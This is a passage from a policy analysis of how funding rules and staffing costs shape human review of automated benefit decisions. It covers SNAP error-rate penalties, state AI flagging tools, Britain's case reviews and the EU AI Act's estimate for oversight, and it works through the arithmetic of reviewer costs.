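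HMRC probably lost far more from the delay to its own programme. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, and now estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout. Some of the £68 million shortfall may only be delayed savings, and dropping the PAYE check wasn't the only cause. But the shortfall is more than twice the £28 million that HMRC had expected to spend on this exercise and some smaller ones combined. HMRC has also had to handle more than 22,500 calls and set up a team to answer them. It had not yet worked out the cost of this when the auditors reported. Marks expects the five-year savings to fall below the £350 million announced in 2024.

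A weaker check produces an immediate budget saving, but a different government may have to pay for the repair. A court approved Robodebt's latest settlement in June 2026, eleven years after the original budget measure. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the company that financed the claimants' case was appealing over its share.

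## How funding rules reward automation over checking

Australia was still paying for Robodebt years after the scheme ended. The United States has decided to charge states much sooner for mistakes in food assistance. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries. State employees assess applicants, but the federal government paid for all of the food and, until October 2026, half the administrative costs.

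States therefore controlled a great deal of federal money. If a state hired another caseworker to check claims, it paid half her wages, but the overpayments she prevented saved money for the federal government. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, states have had to pay 75 per cent of administrative costs since October 2026. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will also pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits.

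### Florida's two bills

The first extra cost is for administration, which WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* puts at $50 million a year for Florida. Because the state's share rose by 25 percentage points, the programme's total administrative cost must be about $200 million, of which Florida used to pay $100 million and now pays $150 million. If Florida had kept its spending at $100 million, it could have supported only $133 million of administration, a cut of a third. Instead, the legislature provided $38 million for the first nine months, and the agency has asked for $12.6 million more.

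States with low error rates still have to pay this cost. Utah's rate of 5.54 per cent is low enough to keep its benefits fully funded, but the Utah Office of the Legislative Fiscal Analyst says the new matching rate will cost the state $13 million a year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* cites an official estimate that federal money for administration will fall by nearly $25 billion through 2034. The centre, a research institute, opposes the cuts.

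The second bill depends on the payment error rate, the share of benefit money that a state pays above or below the correct amount. Florida's rate for 2025 was 12.97 per cent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* estimates that at this rate the state would owe about $900 million a year, which implies annual benefits of around $6 billion. The table shows what Florida would owe at other error rates.

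| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Florida's approximate yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $300 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $600 million |
| 10% to just under 13.33% | 15% | $900 million |
| 13.33% or more | None at first | None for one or two years |

The Senate added the exception in the last row for the least accurate states. An error rate of 13.33 per cent or more in 2025 delays the charge by one year, and a rate that high in 2026 delays it by two. Florida's preliminary rate for 2026 averaged 14.61 per cent through May. If the final figure stays above 13.33 per cent, the state will avoid about $1.8 billion over two years because of its high error rate.

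States normally get 120 days to adjust to new rules before their mistakes count. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, announced one set of rules on 31 October 2025 and ended the adjustment period the next day. According to Michigan Public's *Michigan and 21 other states win suit against Trump's USDA* (2026), a federal judge ruled in September that the period could not begin before the department had issued its instructions. The department has since allowed states to recalculate their error rates, which WLRN describes as a possible lifeline for Florida. But if recalculation lowered Florida's rate from 14.6 to 13 per cent, the state would lose the delay and face the $900 million bill again.

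New Jersey cut its error rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent in a single year. As a result, it lost its chance of a delay and may now owe about $100 million. It still gains in the longer run, because at its old rate it would eventually have owed three times as much.

The bands also make tiny differences expensive. Nebraska's rate was 5.90 per cent, and another tenth of a percentage point could cost it about $20 million a year. The rate comes from a sample of cases, so chance alone could probably produce a difference that small. But a state that improved from 9.9 to 8.1 per cent would stay in the same band and still pay 10 per cent of its benefit costs.

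### Why a refusal costs the state nothing

The error rate comes from a sample audit, a good but limited method. The State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* explains that each month the state draws a random sample of households in the programme and checks whether each should receive benefits and how much. Federal staff then recheck about half of those reviews. The sample can't include households that the state has turned away, because they aren't in the programme.

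Suppose Dana has no wages and is still waiting for her unemployment benefit. She applies for food assistance and should get $200 a month.

| What the state does | Monthly error that counts | What Dana loses each month |
|---|---|---|
| Pays her $300 | $100 | Nothing at first, but she must repay the excess |
| Pays her $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Refuses her claim | $0 | $200 |

The refusal does Dana the most harm but adds nothing to the error rate. From October 2027, it would also save $20 a month for a state that has to pay 10 per cent of benefits. Federal officials measure wrongful denials separately, and the result does not affect either of the new bills. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice.

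Most difficult claims are merely doubtful. Suppose one of Dana's payslips is missing, and her caseworker thinks there is a one in five chance that she doesn't qualify. Approving the claim adds an expected $40 a month to the state's errors. Calling the warehouse would help settle whether she qualifies, but it takes staff time, and the state now pays three quarters of the cost. Asking Dana for another document takes a minute, and if she doesn't send it, the caseworker can close her application without affecting the error rate.

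The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that some states have added paperwork to try to reduce errors. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, argues in a 2026 letter to the state, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, that the law creates an incentive to err on the side of denial. This is right about applicants but less so about people already in the programme. Underpaying a family adds to a state's error rate just as much as overpaying it, so the state has no reason to underpay everyone.

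National SNAP participation fell by more than 11 per cent in the year to March 2026, to just over 37 million people, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). In Michigan, it fell by nearly 12 per cent between June 2025 and August 2026. But the Act also extended work requirements and removed many immigrants' eligibility, so the fall doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused because states wanted to protect their error rates. In the Detroit Free Press' *More than 167,000 Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (2026), Erin Frisch, a senior Michigan official, said people were dropping out because they missed or didn't understand messages about their new responsibilities. Some of them presumably still qualified.

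Arizona is the most suspicious case. SNAP participation there fell from about 925,000 people in January 2025 to 435,000 in April 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that participation fell about as fast among children as among adults in late 2025, which is hard to explain by work rules for adults. An opinion column in the Arizona Daily Star, *Arizona's SNAP numbers way down. It's not because of fraud*, suggests that fear of penalties made an understaffed agency work very slowly. A special federal grant had run out, and the number of employees reviewing applications fell from 1,370 to 880 in the year to July 2025. In December 2025, 18,000 applications had been waiting for more than 30 days.

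The state's welfare director offers another explanation, that Arizona applied the new rules faster than other states. Arizona's error rate also rose from 8.84 per cent in 2024 to 10.80 per cent in 2025, as the state was losing staff. We would expect such a rise if heavier workloads cause mistakes, but this is only one state, and much else changed that year.

### Hiring takes longer than the deadline allows

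The lower federal funding rate applies to administrative spending on both caseworkers and software, so the cut does not by itself favour software. At the Roosevelt Institute's figure of $63 an hour, the state's share of an hour of a caseworker's time rises from $31.50 to $47.25. Its share of a $1 million software contract would rise by the same proportion, from $500,000 to $750,000.

Matching rules can favour software over staff if they reimburse it at a higher rate. If a programme reimbursed 80 per cent of what a state spent on software but 50 per cent of wages, a $1 million system would cost the state $200,000, while $1 million in reviewers' wages would cost it $500,000. A finance director could then choose the system even if the reviewers would prevent somewhat more mistakes.

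In SNAP, the pressure to buy software comes mainly from timing. A state's bill for the year beginning in October 2027 depends on its error rate in fiscal year 2025 or 2026, whichever the state chooses. The next year's bill depends on the 2026 rate, and the one after that on the 2027 rate. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, new caseworkers often need a year or more to become fully proficient. A caseworker hired in October 2026 might therefore not have her full effect on the error rate until fiscal year 2028. If this pattern continues, that rate will determine the bill for the year beginning in October 2030, four years after the state began to pay her.

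The centre warns that new technology can also take several years to develop and install. But states can apparently add a tool that flags suspect cases much faster than they can replace the underlying system, since Michigan and Nevada both reported results within months.

Vendors see the penalties as a chance to sell software to states. In a press release, SAS (2025), an American software company, warned states of penalties that could exceed $1 billion a year and offered them its product for finding payment errors. John Maynard, who helps design the company's systems, had spent three months travelling to dozens of states to discuss it. He said that what had been a "nice-to-have" was now a "must-have".

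States are still spending money on staff. Michigan Capitol Confidential obtained Michigan's spending plan through a records request and reported it in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. The plan includes $12 million for information technology, $10 million for staff and overtime, $6 million for the consultancy McKinsey and $5 million for an advertising campaign. The remaining $4.5 million continues an earlier project. Technology, the largest item, gets only slightly more than staff, and the whole plan costs an eighth of the $300 million that Michigan could owe for a single year.

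### The tools in four states

Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes these purchases as millions of dollars spent on untested systems. Marketplace interviewed Rebecca Plevin, who investigated the purchases for the news organisation Proof News. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) relays many of her findings, and the table combines them with figures from WLRN and Michigan Capitol Confidential.

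| State | What the software does | Cost | Claimed result | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Reads cases for errors before approval | Unclear; the state's plan has $12 million for all IT | $150,000 in potential errors | Not disclosed |
| Nevada | Scores existing cases for risk each month | About $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments | No rate given; the state denies any wrongful refusals or delays |
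| West Virginia | Uses the same SAS product | Nearly $900,000 | Not fully running until early 2027 | None yet |
| Florida | Looks for wrong decisions and their causes | $4 million | Contract signed in September 2026 | None yet |

#### Michigan's $150,000

Michigan's tool is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, described it to a state Senate subcommittee on 17 March 2026. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* quotes him saying the department had done 17,500 case reads in three months, and reports that about 1,500 reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. Blake, following Proof News, instead attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads.

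Michigan Public's version is probably right, because it quotes Knezek's testimony directly and distinguishes between the two numbers. The difference matters because the tool found $100 per case at 1,500 reads, but less than $9 per case at 17,500.

Michigan's own error rate provides a standard for judging those amounts. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Michigan's Options to Respond to Shrinking SNAP Benefits Would Minimize Economic Disruption* puts the state's benefits in 2025 at $3.1 billion for about 780,000 households, or roughly $331 a month each. At an error rate of 9.89 per cent, about $33 of that was wrong. A perfect reviewer who opened 1,500 cases at random would therefore have found around $49,000 in monthly errors, and one who opened 17,500 would have found around $573,000. So the tool found either three times as much as a perfect random check or only about a quarter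 as much. (This assumes that Knezek was counting monthly amounts.)

These were potential errors. If a caseworker checked one and found the payment correct, it shouldn't count as a saving. MiCARA also checks cases before approval, so it can't catch later changes, such as a pay rise that a family forgets to report. The state lists unreported changes of this kind as a cause of payment errors.

Knezek told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). But according to the state's own website, the error rate is not a measure of fraud, and most errors are unintentional. Knezek also said that households of one or two people had the most errors, while bigger households had the largest errors in dollars. Because the federal error rate is a share of dollars, Michigan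 has a reason to focus most of its checks on larger families.

#### The missing false-flag rate

Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that turns out to be correct, so it is impossible to say how much work the tool creates or how many families it delays. If a tool flags 1,000 cases and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the checks cost $15,750 at the Roosevelt Institute's hourly figure. If 300 of the cases contain an error, the state spends about $53 per error found. If only 30 do, it spends $525 per error, and 970 households have had correct claims questioned.

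A department spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The merit-staffing rules already require something close to this, and applicants can't tell from the statement whether the specialist has time to disagree with the tool. Michigan's experience with MiDAS makes that an obvious question. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked the department for its procedures for reviewing flags and any records of false or unreliable results. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

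Some of this information may already exist. According to the ACLU of Michigan, federal guidance requires states to get approval before using machine learning to assess SNAP benefits. The request must summarise how the state will monitor the tool's accuracy and audit individual actions when someone appeals. The group didn't know whether Michigan had made a request.

#### Nevada and its $50 million threshold

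Nevada has a much easier target. Its error rate was 6.22 per cent, which would cost it about $50 million a year, but it would owe nothing if the rate fell below 6 per cent. The $50 million cost implies yearly benefits of about $1 billion, so the state needs to eliminate a little over $2.2 million in errors a year to get below that threshold.

SAS (2026) says that in the first two months, caseworkers using its scores identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments. If those overpayments would otherwise have continued for a year, they would have totalled $1.56 million, about 70 per cent of what Nevada needs. For a state in this position, spending $1 million on the tool looks sensible even if it works only moderately well.

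But the $130,000 doesn't show that the software chose the right cases. About 9 per cent of SNAP money nationally is overpaid, so caseworkers who opened files at random would also have found some overpayments. Nevada could measure the difference by mixing randomly chosen cases in with the high-scoring ones.

SAS also reported only overpayments. Underpayments count equally towards Nevada's error rate, so the state has as much reason to look for them, and families would gain from the corrections. The funding rules would not reward the state for searching through the applications it turned down.

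#### Florida's rising errors

Florida's average error rate rose from 14.49 per cent through March to 14.61 per cent through May, but the agency didn't sign its contract with Executive Information Solutions until 11 September. The rise therefore doesn't support WLRN's suggestion that the state's attempt to lower the rate "appears to have had the opposite effect". Even the complete figure for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, will cover less than three weeks of the contract.

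Florida's budget shows how differently a legislature can treat an AI tool and the cost that tool is meant to avoid. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, reports that Republican leaders added the $4 million for the tool just before they finalised the budget. The agency's latest budget request contains a one-dollar placeholder for its possible share of benefits, which could approach $1 billion.

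Government Executive (2026) describes a new tool that, instead of looking for overpayments, answers caseworkers' questions about the rules, cites its sources, and leaves the decision to them. Such a tool could prevent wrongful refusals as well as overpayments, because a caseworker who misunderstands a rule can make either mistake. A state that bought it would see only part of the benefit in its error rate.

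### The case for charging states

CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* reports that food stamp payment errors came to more than $10 billion in 2025, out of $95.7 billion in benefits. Most were honest mistakes, but a family that receives too much must still repay it, usually through smaller payments in later months. A check that prevents an overpayment therefore also spares the family a debt.

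Under the old rules, the federal government paid for all benefits but only half of administration. The House Agriculture Committee's *Holding States Accountable* puts federal spending under those rules between 2026 and 2035 at $1.12 trillion for benefits and $61.7 billion for administration. Suppose a state spent $100 on checks that prevented $300 in overpayments. The public would be $200 better off, but the state would have paid $50 and saved nothing on benefits. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Impact of P.L. 119-21, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025) explains that states with error rates of 6 per cent or more already had to write a plan to correct them. That requirement is a much weaker incentive than a bill for several hundred million dollars.

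The Act makes states bear some of the cost of their mistakes, which is a reasonable aim, but it does so rather clumsily. Under the new rules, the same $100 of checks costs the state $75. Even if the state pays 15 per cent of benefits, it saves only $45 of the $300 directly, so it still loses money on the checks unless they help move it into a lower band. The financial reward therefore comes almost entirely from crossing a threshold. Michigan would have to eliminate nearly $60 million in errors a year to get below 8 per cent, which would save it about $150 million. Eliminating $55 million would save it very little.

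Bridge Michigan's *Michigan set to lose millions under Trump SNAP reforms* reported that Knezek gave senators a worst case of $481 million a year. Michigan can't owe that much in the first year, because it can use its 2025 rate and pay 10 per cent, but it could in the second, when only the 2026 rate counts.

When Congress made errors more expensive for states, it also cut its share of administrative costs, which made each check more expensive for them too. It could have charged states for errors and kept paying half the cost of preventing them. A state with plenty of money might respond by hiring staff, but one that is short of money has more reason to choose something cheaper, such as software or another form for applicants to fill in.

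There is no evidence yet on whether the penalties make states more accurate. Most of fiscal year 2025 was over when Trump signed the Act, so that year's rates reveal little about its effect, though the national error rate fell slightly, from 10.93 per cent in 2024 to 10.62 per cent in 2025, and nearly a quarter of states improved by at least one percentage point. USDA will publish the 2026 rates by June 2027, but those will also reflect a 43-day government shutdown and months of confusion over the new rules.

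Vollers reports in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties* that states are considering proposals to verify households' eligibility more often, in some cases every month. She notes that more frequent checks could add to agencies' work without lowering their error rates, especially if agencies don't get money to handle the extra paperwork.

The best argument for the software is that it could send a small number of caseworkers to the cases that most need them. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, advises states to try such tools in a few small counties first and to watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Watching for drops would cost almost nothing and would give some warning of wrongful refusals, which the payment error rate leaves out.

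### Selecting benefit claims for review in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions runs a large programme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-examine claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. A member of staff will still make each decision. The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

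The Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, so 79 of every 100 people reviewed had to prove their circumstances although nothing was wrong with their payments. If using a model to select cases doubled the success rate to 42 per cent, staff could find the same 21 errors in 50 reviews, and the number of people reviewed unnecessarily would fall from 79 to 29.

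The department could also keep doing 100 reviews and find 42 errors, but it would still put 58 people through a review without finding an error. A manager with a savings target would probably prefer this. The Administrative Fairness Lab also worries that a model trained on the results of past reviews could repeat the pattern of the department's earlier tools, which disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system, so claimants may not find out why the model selected them.

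Calculating the return on reviewers' pay also requires knowing what the reviews cost, not just the £1.7 billion. The Treasury's rules don't let the department use savings on benefits to pay staff, so it has to bid for money for reviewers' wages. HM Revenue & Customs did this for its child benefit checks, supporting its bid with a forecast of the savings.

Nobody could forecast a saving from a team that looks for wrongful refusals. Suppose ten reviewers cost £400,000 a year. If they find £2 million in overpayments, the public finances are £1.6 million better off. If they instead reopen refused claims and find £2 million that the department should have paid, the public finances are £2.4 million worse off, even though the reviewers have corrected the same amount of error.

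## What adequate review would cost

An agency that can't promise savings has to justify its reviewers by what they cost and how many mistakes they correct. The cost is fairly easy to estimate, but the number of corrections is much harder because it depends on how many errors the reviewers notice.

### How many reviewers an agency needs

**staff needed = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ (60 × productive hours per employee)**

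Productive hours are the hours in a year that an employee spends reviewing cases. A full-time American post has about 2,080 paid hours a year, but holidays, sickness, meetings and training take up many of them. The example below assumes 1,400 productive hours, which is a guess that an agency should replace with a figure from its own records.

Suppose an agency makes 200,000 automated decisions a year and gets 5 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each decision would take 4 million minutes a year. One employee has 84,000 minutes a year for this work, so the agency would need about 48 reviewers. At the Roosevelt Institute's average of $63 an hour in pay and benefits, each reviewer would cost about $131,000 a year, and the full staff would cost $6.24 million.

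Staff time costs $63 an hour, but an hour of actual review costs $93.60 because the agency also pays staff for hours they don't spend reviewing. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 claims costs $157,500 at the $63 rate, but about $234,000 if the agency has to hire reviewers.

The table compares three ways of reviewing the 200,000 decisions. In the last row, software flags 15 per cent of cases, and these contain 60 per cent of the errors. The last two columns assume that twenty-minute reviews catch half of the errors in the files they cover.

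| Review | Staff | Yearly cost | Errors in the files reviewed | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty minutes on every case | 48 | $6.24 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | $1,250 |
| Two minutes on every case | 5 | $0.62 million | 10,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Twenty minutes on flagged cases | 7 | $0.94 million | 6,000 | 3,000 | $310 |

All of these figures rest on assumptions except the $63 an hour, which is an average for public administrators and may not match what reviewers would cost. Public administrators' pay varies widely, and the Roosevelt Institute estimates that about a quarter of administrative support workers in the field earn less than $15 an hour before benefits. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, checking every case would cost about $4 million. Neither hourly rate includes managers, offices or computers.

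Twenty minutes is a reasonable allowance. Authorizers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs average about 21 minutes, which would cost about $33 at the same rate.

A two-minute check can easily have a lower average cost per error caught than a twenty-minute review, but that average doesn't show whether the longer review is worth funding. The check costs a tenth as much, so if it catches more than 5 per cent of the errors, it costs less per error than the longer review's $1,250. If it catches 15 per cent, or 1,500 errors, each costs about $420. Extending the review to twenty minutes would catch another 3,500 errors for an extra $5.6 million, or about $1,600 each. The agency has to decide whether catching the errors in those 3,500 people's cases is worth that much.

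Also reviewing the 170,000 cases the model did not flag would cost $5.3 million and catch 2,000 of the 4,000 errors among them, at about $2,650 each. An agency with little money would reasonably start with the flagged cases, where one file in five contains an error, close to the 21 per cent success rate of Britain's Targeted Case Review. But if the model chose cases no better than chance, it would flag only 15 per cent of the errors, and catching each one would again cost $1,250.

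Nobody looks at the other 4,000 errors, which would include most of the wrongful refusals if the agency built the model to find overpayments. The cheaper design may also break the American merit-staffing rules, and a British agency might have to review unflagged decisions whenever claimants asked.

### How much depends on the catch rate

The least certain number in the calculation is the catch rate, the share of errors in the reviewed files that reviewers notice and correct. In the next table, only that rate changes, and each review still takes twenty minutes.

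| Share of errors caught | Cost per error, every case reviewed | Cost per error, flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,240 | $1,560 |
| 25% | $2,500 | $620 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $310 |
| 80% | $780 | $195 |

The assumption of 50 per cent has only weak support. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine puzzles, people who saw the software's advice from the start rejected 41 per cent of its flawed recommendations with a timer running and 59 per cent without one. But errors were far more common in those puzzles than they are here, so the true rate could well be below 50 per cent.

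Improving the catch rate may be worth paying for. With the timer running, people who had to answer before seeing the advice took about a third longer and rejected 56 per cent of the flawed recommendations. If the same happened with flagged cases, the agency would catch 3,360 errors a year instead of 2,460, and the yearly cost would rise to about $1.26 million. The cost per error caught would hardly change, at roughly $375.

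Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they overturned 1 per cent of the 190,000 correct ones, they would create 1,900 new errors while correcting 5,000. There would be 3,100 fewer errors overall, at a cost of about $2,000 each. If they overturned about 2.6 per cent, the agency would spend $6.24 million without reducing the number of wrong decisions.

Flagged cases include fewer correct decisions, so reviewers would have to overturn a larger share of those correct decisions, 12.5 per cent, to cancel out the 3,000 errors they caught. Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges shows that harmful overrides are a real danger, at least when people are predicting behaviour. An agency should therefore count the errors its reviewers introduce before it pays them to look at every file.

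Whether $1,250 is too much depends on how much harm the error does. The Roosevelt Institute puts the average American food assistance payment at $187 a month. At that rate, a family wrongly refused assistance would lose $310 in less than two months and $1,250 in nearly seven. This comparison understates the harm, because a family that misses two months of food money may also fall behind on the rent. On the other hand, benefits transfer money from taxpayers to claimants, while review uses up staff time that could have gone to something else. But a government that promises people a benefit has already decided that they should get it.

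### Costs outside the formula

The formula assumes that the agency can fill its posts. The Roosevelt Institute cites an analysis in which the number of applicants for government jobs fell by half between 2021 and 2022, and reports that a quarter of public sector jobs in Hawaii were unfilled. If a quarter of the 48 posts were vacant, the remaining 36 reviewers would have only fifteen minutes for each case, and the agency's accounts would show the underspending as a saving.

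New reviewers need training before they can review decisions. If a fifth of the 48 reviewers left every year and each replacement trained for three months, the agency would pay about $312,000 a year for training time. This estimate is conservative if full proficiency often takes a year or more, as it does in American food assistance.

Reviewers also need access to the evidence. If fetching records from another system added five minutes to each case, the cost of reviewing every case would rise by $1.56 million a year. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* includes adequate resourcing, transparent interfaces and structured feedback among the practices that make meaningful human intervention possible. A better screen that saved five minutes a case would save $1.56 million a year and could quickly pay for itself, though the agency might have to fund it from a different budget.

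Better review should prevent some appeals, but probably not enough to pay for itself. Ho and colleagues report that, according to Nevada officials, deciding an unemployment appeal used to take several hours. Three hours would cost about $280 at the rate used here, nine times as much as a twenty-minute review. If one wrong decision in five leads to an appeal, correcting 5,000 errors would prevent 1,000 appeals and save about $280,000, less than 5 per cent of the $6.24 million. If four in five led to an appeal, the saving would still be only about $1.1 million.

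An audit is cheap by comparison. An expert who spent 45 minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would need 750 hours, roughly half a full-time post, and cost about $70,000. She would find around 50 errors and could estimate the error rate at 5 per cent, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Without an audit, the agency would have to guess the error rate and the share of errors that go unflagged, both of which it needs for its budget.

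### The European figure for human oversight

The European Commission's yearly figure for human oversight under the AI Act is €7,764 for each AI system. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which builds it from three parts:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | €6,400 |
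| Additional software | €500 |
| 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour | €864 |

The calculation leaves out both the number of decisions the system makes and the time a person spends on each, so it gives the same oversight cost for a system that decides 200 cases a year as for one that decides 200,000. Spread over 200,000 decisions, €7,764 is about four cents each, which pays for a little over four seconds of work at the study's hourly rate. Spending twenty minutes on every decision would cost about €2.1 million at that rate, roughly 275 times as much.

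The figure makes more sense as the cost of monitoring a system than of reviewing its decisions. A data scientist could spend half a day a week looking for unusual patterns, and could shut the software down if it failed. The study estimates costs for an average firm and an AI system worth €170,000, and many such systems make no decisions about individuals. It also describes human oversight as hard to price, and its list of unknowns includes what kind of oversight will count as meaningful and whether compliance will require redesigning the system.

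But the study also describes the more expensive kind of oversight. In its first example, software's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it, as when only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. Dana's claim is very similar. The 27 hours include eight for staff training, which would give each of the 48 reviewers ten minutes. A benefits office that budgeted €7,764 could say it had used the official estimate and still have almost nobody to read the files.

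The European figure, like the British regulator's £111 for reading its guidance, is an estimate of what a new rule would cost the organisations subject to it. A finance ministry can't use either estimate to work out how many caseworkers to fund.

### Other ways to spend the money

The $6.24 million could also pay for more people to decide cases, which might prevent errors instead of catching them later. One reason to prefer this is Green's argument that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is sound is harder than making a prediction oneself, so human oversight gives people a harder job than they had before. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. But, as Lipsky warned, the agency may use the new staff to process more cases at the old speed unless it also caps their caseloads.

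#### Proof before adoption

Green would rather make agencies prove that a system works before they use it, an approach he calls institutional oversight. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that people can oversee it. In the second, the agency publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it.

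The report has to establish whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. Adding up Dana's wages needs little discretion, so software that has passed those tests could take the main role. Deciding whether she had a good reason to leave the warehouse needs more discretion, so a person should normally decide, and the agency should bring in software only if research shows that it helps.

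If the agency still wants people and software to work together, it has to test them together. Green suggests testing first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if these tests indicate that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it as expected. It would then keep monitoring how staff use the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

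A test in which 40 caseworkers each spent two days reviewing sample files would cost about $60,000 in staff time, less than 1 per cent of the cost of reviewing every case for a year. Giving each caseworker ten files with planted errors would produce 400 in total, enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about five percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider if caseworkers differ a great deal. The agency could then replace the weakest estimate in the staffing calculation with a measured one, although caseworkers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

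Agencies may keep a bad human process because it doesn't have to pass the test that software does. Ho and colleagues describe Missouri's food assistance agency, which refused people for missing interviews that it had too few staff to hold. One office had a queue out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. A federal court ordered the agency to report on its performance. A requirement that applied only to software would not have helped those applicants, and might have discouraged the agency from trying something better. Green rightly replies in a note that rejecting an algorithm doesn't require leaving everything as it is, but other reforms also cost money, and an agency as short of staff as Missouri's may have little to spare.

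Approving a system before it is deployed also doesn't protect its review staffing afterward. A city council could approve a system because tests showed that reviewers with twenty minutes per case caught most errors, and then cut the number of reviewers two budgets later. The monitoring Green proposes might reveal the consequences, but it would be safer to make approval lapse if the time per case fell below the level in the tests.

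#### Continuous evaluation

Ho and colleagues put more weight on what happens after launch. They argue that American constitutional law already implies a duty to evaluate, because courts assessing a procedure must consider how likely it is to wrongly deprive people of a benefit, and an agency that has never measured its error rate can't tell them. They accept that no existing law states this duty outright.

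Ho and colleagues would match the evaluation to the risk. Software that reads scanned forms might need only an accuracy test and occasional spot checks. A system that decides claims would need tests for bias, field experiments and regular comparison with human decisions. The agency should first measure how well its staff do without the software, then keep measuring both. They would also track how long people wait and whether they can understand and use the service.

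Wisconsin's unemployment agency shows why testing a model only at the start isn't enough. During the pandemic it used a model to clear holds on claims, and eliminated its backlog in a month. State auditors found that the model's projected error rate varied by week, from 5.5 to 26.8 per cent, although an official said it "made no mistakes". They also found that the agency had relied on its initial tests. The agency rejected the call for continuing tests, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

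Those error rates are hard to judge without a comparable figure for staff. Under a federal quality measure, 29 to 33 per cent of determinations had faults, but these include procedural failings such as an inadequate explanation. The software may have been better or worse than the staff. Officials said they had denied no benefits on the basis of the tool, so its mistakes were probably mostly in paying people too readily.

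The best precedent Ho and colleagues offer is the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Congress asked its audit office to test the line in 1978, and about 87 per cent of answers in the first small sample were correct. The IRS objected to the design of the auditors' later tests, and in 1988 it set up its own, which the auditors checked and found reliable. By 2023 it reported that about 90 per cent of its answers on tax law were correct. This record shows that an agency can measure its accuracy for decades, but it is weaker evidence that measuring improves accuracy, because the gain is small and the test questions changed.

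Evaluation did affect the budget, however. In 1989 the IRS tried out software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and early results suggested a 21 per cent improvement in accuracy. The auditors then pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff had used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to provide more money until the IRS did more testing. A finance ministry could apply the same condition to any system whose safety depends on human review.

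On its own, the $70,000 audit would correct only about 50 of the 10,000 errors. It can do far more when many errors have the same cause. If a missing quarter of wages caused 2,000 of the errors, about ten files in the sample would contain that mistake. If correcting the code and reopening the cases cost another $100,000, the agency would fix 2,000 decisions for about $85 each, much less than the $310 it pays for each error that reviewers catch among flagged cases.

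#### Simpler rules

Simpler rules could reduce errors without anyone having to look for them. If a change in the law lowered the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, 2,000 fewer people would get a wrong decision each year. If it also shortened a review from twenty minutes to fifteen, the agency could either save $1.56 million or review a third more files for the same money.

But complicated rules often exist to protect people whose circumstances are unusual. The simplest rule on leaving a job would deny benefits to everyone who resigned, and reviewers would no longer need to read doctors' letters. Dana would lose her benefit even if the software applied that rule perfectly. Green describes this as a conflict between treating everyone alike and responding to individual cases, and he doubts that it has an objective solution. A legislature could make a rule both simpler and more generous, for instance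 by accepting any illness in the family as a good reason to leave, but it would then have to fund the extra benefits.

#### Time saved by automation

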